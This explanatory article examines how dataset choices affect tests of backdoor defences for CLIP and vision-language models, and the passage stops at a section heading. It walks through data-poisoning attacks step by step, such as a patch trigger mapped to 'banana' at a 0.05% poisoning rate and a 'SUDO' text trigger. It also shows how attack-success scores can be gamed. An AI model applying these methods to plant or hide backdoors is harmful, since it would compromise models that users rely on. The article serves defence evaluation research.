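# How the choice of benchmark data affects tests of backdoor defences in multimodal models

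## What is a backdoor in a multimodal model, and how is a defence tested?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. When an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, the model gives an output that the attacker chose in advance, called the target. On all other inputs the model works normally, so its users have little reason to suspect anything. The trigger may be a small patch in one corner of an image, a faint overlay across the whole image, or a word or phrase in text. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning.

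Multimodal models, which handle images and text together, are fairly easy to backdoor because many of them learn from huge collections of captioned images that nobody has checked by hand. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, put the first backdoor into such a model. They often needed to alter only 0.01% of the training examples, about a hundredth of what comparable attacks on ordinary image classifiers had needed.

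*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and re-ran a selection of the defences on image classifiers. How well a defence worked varied substantially with the test setup. A defence's score therefore reflects the test data as well as the defence, and separating the two requires precise definitions of what the models do and what the scores measure.

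### CLIP and generative models

CLIP is a model that matches images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both kinds of embedding are points in the same space. Training pulls an image and its own caption together in that space and pushes mismatched images and captions apart.

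The training procedure takes a batch of N pairs at a time. There are N × N ways to combine an image from the batch with a caption from the batch, and only N of them are real. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_k,T_j\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

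Here I_j and T_j are the embeddings of the j-th image and its caption, scaled to length one. The angle brackets stand for their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The learned temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fractions. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image j, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption j, out of all the images. In a batch of 128 pairs, a model that guessed at random would give each fraction a value of 1/128. The loss shrinks as the fractions approach 1.

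This formula counts an image and a caption as a match because they were paired in the data, whether or not the caption is true. A backdoor attack on CLIP exploits this.

Once trained, CLIP can sort images into classes it was never specifically trained on, which is known as zero-shot classification. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a tench", and computes its embedding. Each test image then gets the label of the description whose embedding is closest to the image's own. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million training images.

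A generative vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and writes a response, such as a caption or the answer to a question. The attacker's target is a piece of text, because the model has no fixed list of classes. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) reports results for LlamaVision, a version of Meta's Llama model that accepts images. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, the unpoisoned model had an accuracy of 71.45% and never produced the attacker's response. When the model had a backdoor triggered by a patch at a random position, its accuracy was 72.15%, and the attack succeeded on 87% or 90% of triggered inputs, depending on how success is counted. When the trigger was the word "SUDO" at the start of the text, the attack succeeded every time.

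### One attack on CLIP, step by step

For example, in *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) chose the ImageNet class "banana" as the target. They picked 1,500 images at random from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3 million captioned images from the web, and put a small patch on each. They then replaced the images' captions with descriptions of the target, such as "a photo of a banana", put the altered pairs back, and trained a CLIP model on the whole collection as usual.

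Consider what the loss does with one of these pairs, say a picture of a dog with the patch on it and a banana caption. It counts as a real pair, so training moves the embedding of the patched dog towards the embedding of the caption. The same happens to a patched car and a patched beach. The one thing these images reliably share is the patch, and the image encoder comes to treat it as strong evidence of a banana. (Training could in principle shift the captions instead, which is why Carlini and Terzis varied the wording: moving the patched images is then the simpler solution.)

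The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the patch to any image before the model classifies it. In this experiment, the model labelled 99.94% of ImageNet images with the patch as bananas. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 19.06%, which is similar to that of other CLIP models trained on datasets this small.

The backdoor also shows in the model's embeddings. Bansal and colleagues compared the embeddings of 500 images before and after adding a faint overlay, another kind of trigger. In a never-poisoned model, the average distance between the two versions was 0.4 on their scale, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.8. In the poisoned model it was 1.62, a similarity of only 0.19, because the overlay affected the embedding more than nearly everything else in the picture.

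A dirty-label attack changes the captions or labels of the poisoned examples, while a clean-label attack leaves them correct. Bansal and colleagues tested a clean-label attack on CLIP by putting the trigger only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, so that a person checking the image-caption pairs would find no mismatch. The attack succeeded on 83.58% of triggered images.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training examples that the attacker has altered:

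$$\text{poisoning rate}=\frac{\text{poisoned examples}}{\text{all training examples}}$$

With 1,500 poisoned images in 3 million, the poisoning rate is 0.05%. In a later experiment, Bansal and colleagues started from OpenAI's released CLIP and trained it further on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. That rate is 0.3%, but it leaves out the 400 million pairs CLIP had already been trained on. Later studies tend to keep such choices. *Neural Antidote* (2025), which is about repairing CLIP, kept both banana as the target label and the 0.3% rate to match earlier studies.

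### Kinds of defence

A defender can intervene at four points, which correspond to the stages that *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses to organise 32 defences for image classifiers.

- Filtering removes suspicious examples before training; for CLIP, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, flag images whose embeddings have unusually few close neighbours.
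- Robust training changes the training procedure so that the model does not pick up the link between trigger and target, even with poison in the data.
- Repair takes a finished model and removes the backdoor from it, as CleanCLIP does by training the model further on clean image-caption pairs.
- Input detection checks each input when the model is in use, and rejects or corrects those that seem to carry a trigger.

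Most published defences work on a model after training, for example by repairing it. Abad and colleagues placed nearly 60% of the defences they surveyed in this group and 33% in the group that acts during training.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Nearly every test reports two numbers. Clean accuracy (CA) is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs, not already belonging to the target, on which the model gives the target output. In the notation of *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), slightly simplified,

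$$\text{CA}=P\big[\hat{y}(x)=y\big],\qquad \text{ASR}=P\big[\hat{y}(\mathcal{T}(x))=t \;\big|\; y\neq t\big]$$

where x is an image, y its correct label, ŷ(x) the label the model gives it, 𝒯(x) the same image with the trigger added, and t the target. A good defence leaves CA high and brings ASR down.

For generative models, the tester checks whether the response contains the attacker's text and needs a separate measure of ordinary quality. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) uses photographs from the COCO dataset and scores captions with measures including CIDEr, which reflects how closely a generated caption matches human-written ones. The undefended model had an ASR of at least 96% under all six attacks in the paper.

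The condition y ≠ t in the ASR formula is easy to overlook. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a validation set of 50,000 images, 50 in each class. If the target is "banana", the 50 photographs of bananas must be left out of the count, leaving 49,950, because a model that ignored the patch would still correctly label them bananas. Including them would raise the ASR of a perfect model with no backdoor only from zero to 0.1% (50/50,000). On CIFAR-10, a popular set of small images with ten classes and 1,000 test images in each, the same mistake would raise it to 10%.

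Bansal and colleagues' experiment on OpenAI's CLIP supplies real figures. The image counts below follow from their rounded percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Untouched images labelled correctly, of 50,000 | ASR | Triggered images labelled "banana", of 49,950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 59.6% | 29,800 | 0% | 0 |
| Poisoned, undefended | 58.4% | 29,200 | 94.6% | about 47,250 |
| Poisoned, then repaired | 57% | 28,500 | 17% | about 8,490 |

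The 17% in the last row is hard to interpret on its own. It is nearly 78 percentage points lower than the figure for the undefended model, but compared with the never-poisoned model, it means the patch still works on about 8,500 photographs.

A test that leaves out the undefended model can make a defence look more effective than it is, because some attacks are weak to begin with. *SAGE* (2026) reports results for image classifiers under attacks that have no trigger and aim at one particular image. Without any defence, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials and Feature Collision in only 15–35%. On CIFAR-10 the defence reduced both to 0%, which is a much larger improvement against Bullseye Polytope.

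A never-poisoned model is needed for comparison because ordinary classifiers confuse similar things, so ASR can be above zero even without a backdoor. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured how often image classifiers trained on entirely correct labels still sent triggered images of one class to the attacker's target. The rate was 0.1% for trucks with "deer" as the target and 6.1% for dogs with "cat" as the target. A defended model with an ASR of 6% would therefore be about level with a never-poisoned model for dogs and cats, but its ASR would be sixty times the never-poisoned rate for trucks and deer.

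Some triggers also work on models that contain no backdoor. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), the trigger is a faint pattern computed to shift a classifier's prediction towards the target class. It worked 41% to 76% of the time on image classifiers that had never been poisoned, and 82% to 97% of the time on poisoned ones. A defence could therefore remove the effects of the poisoning completely and still leave a high ASR against such a trigger.

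In the table's CLIP comparison, the poisoned model had extra training on 500,000 pairs and the never-poisoned model did not, so the 1.2-point difference in clean accuracy could come from the poison or from the extra training. A stricter comparison would give a second copy of CLIP the same extra training with the 1,500 poisoned pairs restored to their original state.

### Where data enters a test

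A test of this kind draws on data in four places:

- the training pool, on which the model trains and into which the attacker puts the poisoned examples;
- the cleaning set, assumed free of poison, which the defender uses to repair or inspect the model;
- the clean test set, which yields clean accuracy;
- the triggered test set, usually the same test images with the trigger added and the target class left out, which yields ASR.

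The experiment on OpenAI's CLIP used a pool of 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions for the poisoned stage and 250,000 clean pairs from the same collection for cleaning. The defender therefore had the advantage of clean data from the same source as the poisoned data. Both test sets came from ImageNet, a different source from the training data, and each test image had a single class label instead of a caption.

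How much each of the four matters depends on the defence. A filter works on the training pool and may need no cleaning set, whereas someone who repairs a downloaded model may never see the pool. Abad and colleagues describe access to a clean set of held-out data as a standard assumption in the field. This assumption is harder to meet for multimodal models than for small classifiers. Wu and colleagues give several repair methods 5% of the training data as a clean subset, which for CIFAR-10 means 2,500 images. For Conceptual Captions, someone would have to confirm that 150,000 pairs were clean to provide the same share.

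### What a score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments, much like psychological tests. They argue that a score at best measures performance on a specific dataset and problem. It generalises to new examples of the same kind only if the test data are independent of the model, drawn independently from one source, and numerous enough. ImageNet meets the last condition. With 49,950 triggered images, the sampling error on an ASR of 17% is under 0.2 percentage points. But that error accounts only for the choice of test images. Wu and colleagues note that attack performance often varies considerably between repeated runs when the training images that carry the trigger are chosen at random.

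Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) names these assumptions with terms from the social sciences, three of which apply directly to backdoor defences.

**Internal validity** concerns whether the defence, rather than something else in the procedure, caused the drop in ASR. Repairing a model involves additional training, and additional training on clean data might be enough to stop the model responding to the patch. Bansal and colleagues checked this on their smaller CLIP model. Further training with the standard CLIP loss on 100,000 clean pairs left ASR at 99.8%. When they added a term that compares each image, and each caption, with an altered copy of itself, ASR fell to 10.46%. The attack and the clean data were the same both times, so the drop can be attributed to the added term. For a filter,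 the corresponding check is to delete the same number of examples at random. *SAGE* reports how much data each filter removes and how much of that was harmless, because discarding a large share of clean data can lower ASR while damaging the model.

**Construct validity** is the extent to which a score measures the property that people care about. A defender wants the trigger to stop influencing the model, but ASR measures only whether the output is the target. Suppose a defender of the poisoned CLIP guessed the target and removed "a photo of a banana" from the list of 1,000 class descriptions. ASR would drop from 94.6% to zero, and clean accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 points, since only 50 of the 50,000 test images show bananas. Yet the backdoor would be intact. The model would still embed a patched image of a dog among the bananas and give it the nearest remaining label, quite possibly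 another fruit.

Combining the two standard scores does not help. *BackdoorBench* includes a measure called the defence effectiveness rate, which rewards a drop in ASR and penalises a drop in clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\text{CA})+1}{2}$$

Here Δ is the value before the defence minus the value after it. CleanCLIP's repair of OpenAI's model scores 0.88, and deleting "banana" scores 0.97 or more. The trick would show up in robust accuracy, which the same benchmark reports. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly, so it would stay low if the model merely relabelled patched dogs from "banana" to "lemon". Robust accuracy and ASR add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is the share of triggered images that get a wrong label other than the target.

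**External validity** is the extent to which a result holds for other data, other models and other attacks. The 17% in the table was measured with one patch, one target, a cleaning set from one collection of web captions, and ImageNet photographs. It might be similar for satellite images, or for a defender whose only clean data are product photographs, but we can't assume so from this experiment. Even moving the patch can change the result. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 75 images with the patch always in the upper left corner, the backdoor was weaker on test images that had it elsewhere. König and colleagues similarly say that only further experiments on large models can establish whether findings from small ones carry over.

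## Which datasets do published tests use, and do the results hold on larger and harder ones?

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers and found that only about one in five published backdoor defences was tested on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class collection that CLIP studies use for testing. More than 73% of the papers tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Most used three datasets, and few used more than six.

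According to the paper's introduction, 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but according to its conclusion, 73% were tested only on those datasets. The conclusion's claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey, because most papers used three datasets and a paper confined to MNIST and CIFAR-10 could use at most two. The introduction's weaker claim is safer to quote.

The papers also tested few models and attacks, typically one to three types of model and one to five attacks. The models usually included a ResNet, a common design of image classifier. The two most common attacks, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017. BadNets puts a patch on the image, and Blended lays a faint second image over it. The defences may still work in other settings, but most of the original papers offer little evidence about whether they do.

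### Reruns on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences themselves. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training images in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K, with four image classifiers and five attacks. They ran most attacks at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also did runs with no poison to measure the harm a defence does to a healthy model. Excluding two detection methods that the paper counts separately, they ran more than 3,000 experiments, of which 2,798 succeeded.

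The number of defences is 16 in the abstract but 15 in the body of the paper, probably because the paper lists the 16 methods in 15 rows, with two sharing a row. The main comparison includes 13 of the 16. The other three, which detect whether a model contains a backdoor, were tested separately.

On MNIST, several defences did well. PDB, in which the defender plants a protective backdoor, kept clean accuracy near 99% with an attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD, a repair method, gave the best balance of clean accuracy and ASR. On ImageNet-1K, PDB did not finish within ten hours, and only Metasift combined a low ASR with usable accuracy. The table gives averages at a poisoning rate of 1%.

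| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet-1K clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | picks out a clean subset of the training data | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| NAD | retrains the model with a second model as teacher | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | retrains the model on deliberately disturbed images | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
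| Trap and Replace | confines the backdoor to one part of the network, then replaces that part | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| BadExpert | flags suspicious inputs | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | filters outliers from the training data | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |

NAD's accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet is what a model would get by giving every image the same label, since each class has one thousandth of the test images. Its ASR of 50% fits that explanation. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if the label is the target and zero otherwise, so the average would be 50% if half the runs gave every image the target label. I-BAU left the model nearly useless, though its ASR of 0.9% would look excellent if reported alone.

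Metasift had the lowest CIFAR-100 accuracy in the table but was the only defence that held up on ImageNet, so a researcher who screened defences on CIFAR-100 would have rejected it. Tests on a small dataset can therefore make a defence look worse than it is, although the usual worry is that they make it look better.

The defences may have failed on ImageNet because the methods do not scale, or because their settings do not. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably made several of them look worse than they are. Whether the settings are to blame matters more for some failures than for others, because a defender has to notice a problem before adjusting them. A collapse in clean accuracy to 0.1% is obvious, but BadExpert leaves clean accuracy at a healthy 77%, so the defender has no way of knowing that the trigger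 still works more than half the time.

The two halves of the table also cover different sets of attacks. All five attacks worked on at least some CIFAR-100 models. On ImageNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time even without a defence, so the ImageNet averages exclude them. Small differences in accuracy also call for caution. The ResNet-18 trained without poisoned data scored 57.7% on ImageNet, while the poisoned ones scored 64% to 65%. Poison is unlikely to have improved accuracy, so the gap probably reflects differences between training runs.

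To measure how far a defence's results depend on the dataset, the same study introduces the mean absolute difference score:

$$\text{MADS}=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\right|$$

Here E is the number of experiments, |D| is the number of datasets, ASR with subscripts e and i is the result of experiment e on dataset i, and μ is the experiment's mean ASR across all datasets. If a defence leaves an ASR of 0%, 30% and 60% on three datasets, the mean is 30% and the score is (30 + 0 + 30)/3 = 20. A low score shows only that a defence's results are consistent, so one that left the ASR at 80% on every dataset would get the best possible score, 0. The three defences with the lowest scores were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet, the first two badly damaged the model, and PDB did not finish running.

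Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, ran a larger comparison, limited to methods that repair an already trained model. They tested 16 methods against eight attacks on three datasets and four model designs, in 122,236 experiments. Performance varied considerably across settings, and most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones in either overall performance or consistency. Papers that introduce a method usually report that it beats earlier ones, so many of those gains seem to depend on the settings the inventors tested.

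Both studies cover only image classifiers. They are a reason to run the same kind of check on CLIP, but they cannot replace it.

### The usual test for CLIP

Research on CLIP tends to use the same narrow setup, poisoning Conceptual Captions, testing on ImageNet, and using "banana" as the target. The choice of training and test data goes back to Carlini and Terzis, who trained CLIP models from scratch on the 3 million image-caption pairs of Conceptual Captions (CC3M) and measured success by zero-shot classification on ImageNet's classes. For attacks on a single chosen image, they also used 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC, another web collection.

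Carlini and Terzis drew their target classes at random from ImageNet and trained 32 models for each configuration, because each model could hold only one backdoor. With 0.01% of the pool poisoned, the average attack success rate was about 50%. Drawing targets at random evened out the peculiarities of any single class, which a test with one fixed target cannot do. Two years later, Bansal and colleagues used "banana" as the fixed target in *CleanCLIP*.

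Carlini and Terzis also found that the outcome depends on how the tester turns embeddings into labels. They tested both zero-shot classification and a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet images. With the same CLIP model, a backdoor could work under zero-shot classification and fail with the trained classifier, which they could not explain. Later papers mostly report ASR under zero-shot classification, so their results may not hold for someone who uses CLIP's embeddings in another way.

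Three papers from 2026 show how much of this habit remains. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues) introduces CASCADE, a filter for training pools. The other two defences repair a model after training. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues) alters clean images to move their embeddings as far as possible, then trains the model to move the embeddings back. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues) works out the likely target, reconstructs a trigger that leads to it, and retrains the neurons that respond to that trigger.

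| Paper | Poisoned training pool | Poisoning rate | Target | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | CC3M, from scratch | 0.01% is enough for about 50% ASR | random ImageNet classes | ImageNet |
| Chen and colleagues (CASCADE) | CC3M, plus three other pools for detection only | 0.5% | banana | ImageNet-1K |
| Wang and colleagues (GARD) | 500,000 pairs from CC3M for four attacks, VOC photographs for two | 0.3% on CC3M | mushroom for the two newest attacks | ImageNet-1K, image-text retrieval |
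| Sun and colleagues (InverTune) | 500,000 pairs from CC3M | 0.3% | mushroom, with checks on banana, lemon and ski | ImageNet-1K, COCO retrieval |

The fruit has changed more than the data. CC3M is still the main training pool and ImageNet is still the main test.

InverTune also uses the 1,000 ImageNet classes as its list of possible targets. The attacker in the experiments always picks an ImageNet class, so the true target is always on the list. Sun and colleagues also tested the method with the wrong label. When the true target was mushroom, the ASR after repair was 0.49% with the correct label, 0.97% with agaric (a kind of mushroom that is also an ImageNet class) and 78.88% with bee, an unrelated class. They argue that the 1,000 classes are varied enough to contain a close relative of almost any target. That may be true of everyday objects, but it is less obvious for a company name, a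 public figure or a whole sentence, any of which an attacker on CLIP could choose.

The results do hold on one other kind of test, image-to-text retrieval, in which the model looks for the captions that best fit an image. The attack counts as successful if text about the target appears in the top ten. On photographs from COCO, InverTune cut the attack success rate of BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, from 99.28% to 0.68%, which is similar to its result on ImageNet.

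GARD's retrieval results are more mixed. It kept the ASR below 3% for all six attacks, but against SIG, which overlays a wave pattern on the image, retrieval accuracy fell from 81.12% to 73.45%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by only about 2.5 points with the same attack and defence. The repair data also changed between the two tests, from ImageNet photographs to CC3M pairs, so the larger drop could come from either the change of test or the change of repair data.

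CASCADE's clean accuracy shows a similar gap. On ImageNet, a model trained on the filtered pool averaged 58.17%, against 59.69% for one trained on clean data. On six other image collections it averaged 66.1%, against 72.0% for the original CLIP, and on CIFAR-10 it was nearly 11 points behind. The baselines differ because the original CLIP had no further training on CC3M, so some of the loss may come from that training rather than from the filter. Either way, someone who looked only at ImageNet would underestimate how much accuracy the finished model had lost.

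### CASCADE on four training pools

Chen and colleagues are unusual in testing a multimodal defence on more than one training pool. CASCADE starts from the observation that a poisoned caption does not fit its image. For each pair, a captioning model converts the image's embedding into the text embedding that a suitable caption would have. The filter then computes

$$\Delta=\big|\cos(I,\hat{T})-\cos(I,T)\big|$$

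where I is the embedding of the image, T that of its actual caption and T̂ the generated one. A large Δ suggests that the caption is wrong. Pairs with clearly small values count as clean, and the 100 pairs with the largest values serve as a sample of the poison. The filter then compares the caption of every remaining pair with those 100. Poisoned captions all describe the same target, so they lie close together in the embedding space, and a caption that lies close to the sample is probably poisoned too.

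The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. On CC3M, CASCADE averaged 0.9867 over nine attacks and reached 0.9999 on seven of them. The other datasets were COCO, Visual Genome (photographs with detailed descriptions) and Flickr-PASCAL, which merges two smaller captioned collections. For the eight attacks tested on all four datasets, the average AUROC was 0.992 on CC3M, 0.984 on Visual Genome, 0.983 on COCO and 0.970 on Flickr-PASCAL.

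These AUROC scores are close, and the filter still works on new data. But near 1, a small drop in AUROC can mean a large increase in errors. For BadNets, the score drops from 0.9999 on CC3M to 0.9819 on Flickr-PASCAL, so the filter ranks a clean pair as more suspicious than a poisoned one about once in 55 comparisons instead of once in 10,000. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results on Flickr-PASCAL to its small size, its lack of variety and captions that match their images less closely.

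BadCLIP, by contrast, is the hardest attack to detect on CC3M, at 0.9358, and is easier to detect on the other three pools, at 0.957 to 0.979. Changing the pool therefore affects which attacks look dangerous as well as the overall detection scores.

The COCO result is less independent than it seems because CASCADE's captioning model was trained on COCO. For the three extra pools, the paper reports only CASCADE's AUROC, with no figures for rival filters or for models trained on the data CASCADE kept. When set to catch all the poison on CC3M, CASCADE wrongly flagged 5.79% of clean pairs on average, compared with 7.85% for its closest rival, Huang and colleagues' neighbour-based detector. That gap is small enough that the order could easily change on another pool.

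### Weak and strong CLIP models

A CLIP model trained from scratch on CC3M is a poor classifier. The one Bansal and colleagues poisoned reached only 19% accuracy on ImageNet. The 2026 papers use much stronger models, with clean accuracy between 51% and 67% before any defence. Wang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues reach this accuracy by starting from OpenAI's released CLIP and adding the backdoor through further training. Chen and colleagues do not state their starting point outright, but their model's clean accuracy of about 59% implies the same approach.

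The two set-ups correspond to different threats. Training from scratch represents an attacker who poisons the web data from which a model first learns, but the resulting model is unrealistically weak. Starting from OpenAI's CLIP gives a realistic model, but the attacker adds the backdoor in a short second stage, after the model has learned from 400 million pairs. Neither tests the case that Carlini and Terzis were worried about, a strong model with poison in its original training data. A backdoor learned during the original training might be harder or easier to remove than one added at the end, and we cannot tell which from these experiments.

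A result on the weak model can still be good evidence about cause and effect, as in Bansal and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of further training, but it is much weaker evidence about what a defence achieves for users. Even if a repair completely removed the backdoor from the 19%-accurate model, the model would still mislabel about four in five of the photographs carrying the trigger, just as it would without the trigger.

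Testing on the weak model can also hide how much accuracy a defence loses. In Sun and colleagues' tests, further training on clean CC3M pairs lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned with BadNets, from 58.2% to 54.1%, probably because CC3M is narrower than CLIP's original training data. A model trained only on CC3M has no broader knowledge to lose, so the same defence might appear not to reduce accuracy.

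The amount of backdoor left after repair may also differ. CleanCLIP's repair reduced the ASR to about 10% on the weak model and 17% on the strong one, even though the strong model began with a slightly lower ASR and got two and a half times as much clean data. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether strong models are harder to repair, but they suggest that the weak model's figure is not a safe estimate for the strong one.

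### Why the same poisoning rate can mean different things

A poisoning rate is a fraction of the dataset, so the same rate means more poisoned examples in a larger dataset. At 0.5%, an attacker alters 250 images in CIFAR-100, about 6,400 in ImageNet-1K and 15,000 pairs in a pool of 3 million.

Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct, so the attacker can alter only images that already belong to the target class. The more classes a dataset has, the smaller the share of it the attacker can usually poison: one class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 but only 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues tested one clean-label attack, Narcissus. On ImageNet, even altering every image in the target class gave a poisoning rate below the lowest they used for the other attacks. With no defence, Narcissus succeeded on 47% to 84% of triggered CIFAR-100 images but on less than 2% of triggered ImageNet images.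 The small class size may not be the whole reason, since Narcissus also failed on MNIST, where a class is a tenth of the data. Still, the ImageNet experiments did not test the defences against an effective clean-label attack, even though the larger dataset is usually regarded as the harder test.

A dirty-label attack on CLIP has no such limit, because the attacker can write as many captions about the target as they like. It also needs far less poison. Carlini and Terzis reached an ASR of about 50% by altering 300 pairs in a pool more than twice the size of ImageNet. That is less than a quarter of the number of images in one ImageNet class. Their experiment on the position of the patch used 75 altered pairs, or 0.0025% of the pool.

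Even between two datasets of captioned images, the same poisoning rate can give different results. In attacks on a single chosen image, altering 3 of the 3 million pairs in CC3M succeeded 40% of the time, while altering 15 of the 15 million pairs in YFCC succeeded 20% of the time. The rate was 0.0001% in both cases, and the attack with more altered pairs succeeded less often, so neither the rate nor the number of altered pairs predicts success by itself.

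Papers also calculate the poisoning rate differently. The 0.3% in GARD's and InverTune's experiments would be less than 0.0004% as a share of all the data the model was ever trained on. Dunnett and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones instead of by the total. This makes little difference at 0.3%, but Abad and colleagues' 20% would be 25% by that definition.

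The poisoning rate also affects how well defences work, and a higher rate does not always make them less effective. In the CIFAR-100 reruns, raising the rate from 0.5% to 5% increased the ASR left by BadExpert from 67% to 88%, but lowered the ASR left by Trap and Replace from 27% to 18%. I-BAU stayed at about 25% at both rates. It therefore left a lower ASR than Trap and Replace at 0.5% but a higher one at 5%, so a paper that tested only one rate could have ranked either defence above the other.

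For CLIP, the evidence lacks tests at very low poisoning rates. Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE at rates from 0.3% to 10%, and its AUROC stayed above 0.96 even at 10%. But their lowest rate is 30 times the 0.01% that worked for Carlini and Terzis. With only 75 poisoned pairs in the pool, at least 25 of the 100 pairs that CASCADE takes as its sample of poison would be clean. CASCADE might still work, because when Chen and colleagues deliberately mixed clean pairs into the sample, AUROC was still above 0.87 with 80% of the sample clean. However, the pool in that test had the usual amount of poison, so such a sparse attack remains untested. It's also unclear whether so little poison would work on a model that starts from OpenAI's CLIP, because the 0.01% figure comes from training from scratch.

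### The case for small, shared benchmarks

Large tests need a lot of computing power. The reruns by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing time, counting only the successful ones. Many ImageNet jobs hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Carlini and Terzis trained 96 CLIP models for their backdoor experiments, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 100 per model. Few university groups could do that for every attack and every rival defence. If reviewers insisted on it, papers would probably test fewer attacks and not repeat their runs.

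Small datasets make it practical to repeat an experiment many times, which can reveal instability that a single ImageNet run cannot. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A small dataset is therefore arguably the better choice for testing whether a defence works reliably under fixed conditions.

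The other argument is comparability: if everyone uses the same data, readers can compare results across papers. Abad and colleagues grant this advantage to CIFAR-10, although they worry more about defences that fit one dataset too closely. For CLIP the advantage is smaller than it sounds. All three of the 2026 papers re-ran CleanCLIP as a rival, on the same type of image encoder (a ResNet-50), with poison in CC3M and ImageNet as the test. In all three, each of the attacks below had an ASR of at least 80% before the repair. This is what remained afterwards:

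| Attack | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.62% | 17.13% | 21.95% |
| Blended | 52.36% | 18.43% | 0.10% |
| SIG | 36.72% | 21.72% | 1.18% |
| BadCLIP | 75.17% | 89.60% | 19.97% |

Sun and colleagues report that CleanCLIP works well against BadNets but fails against Blended. Wang and colleagues report the opposite, even though they modelled their repair data on Sun and colleagues' set-up and used the same poisoning rate. The remaining differences are in details that summaries rarely mention, such as the exact trigger, the target and the learning rate. A reader who compared CleanCLIP's score in one paper with a new defence's score in another could easily misjudge which defence is better.

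Using the same dataset is not enough to make scores comparable across papers. Groups would also have to share their poisoned models and the settings they used for each rival defence. Within a single paper, a small benchmark supports a fair comparison because the same people run every defence on the same poisoned models, and most groups have the resources to run it.

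## What happens when the benchmark already contains noise or accidental triggers?

In the CLIP tests described so far, a training pair counts as poisoned if the tester altered it and as clean otherwise. Most of these tests use Conceptual Captions (CC3M), which is unchecked web data, so its "clean" pairs are only assumed to be clean. When Huang and colleagues ran their neighbour-based filter on CC3M without adding any poison, they found junk images and a picture that seems to work as a trigger, although no attacker is known to have planted it.

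### Why poisoned pairs stand out

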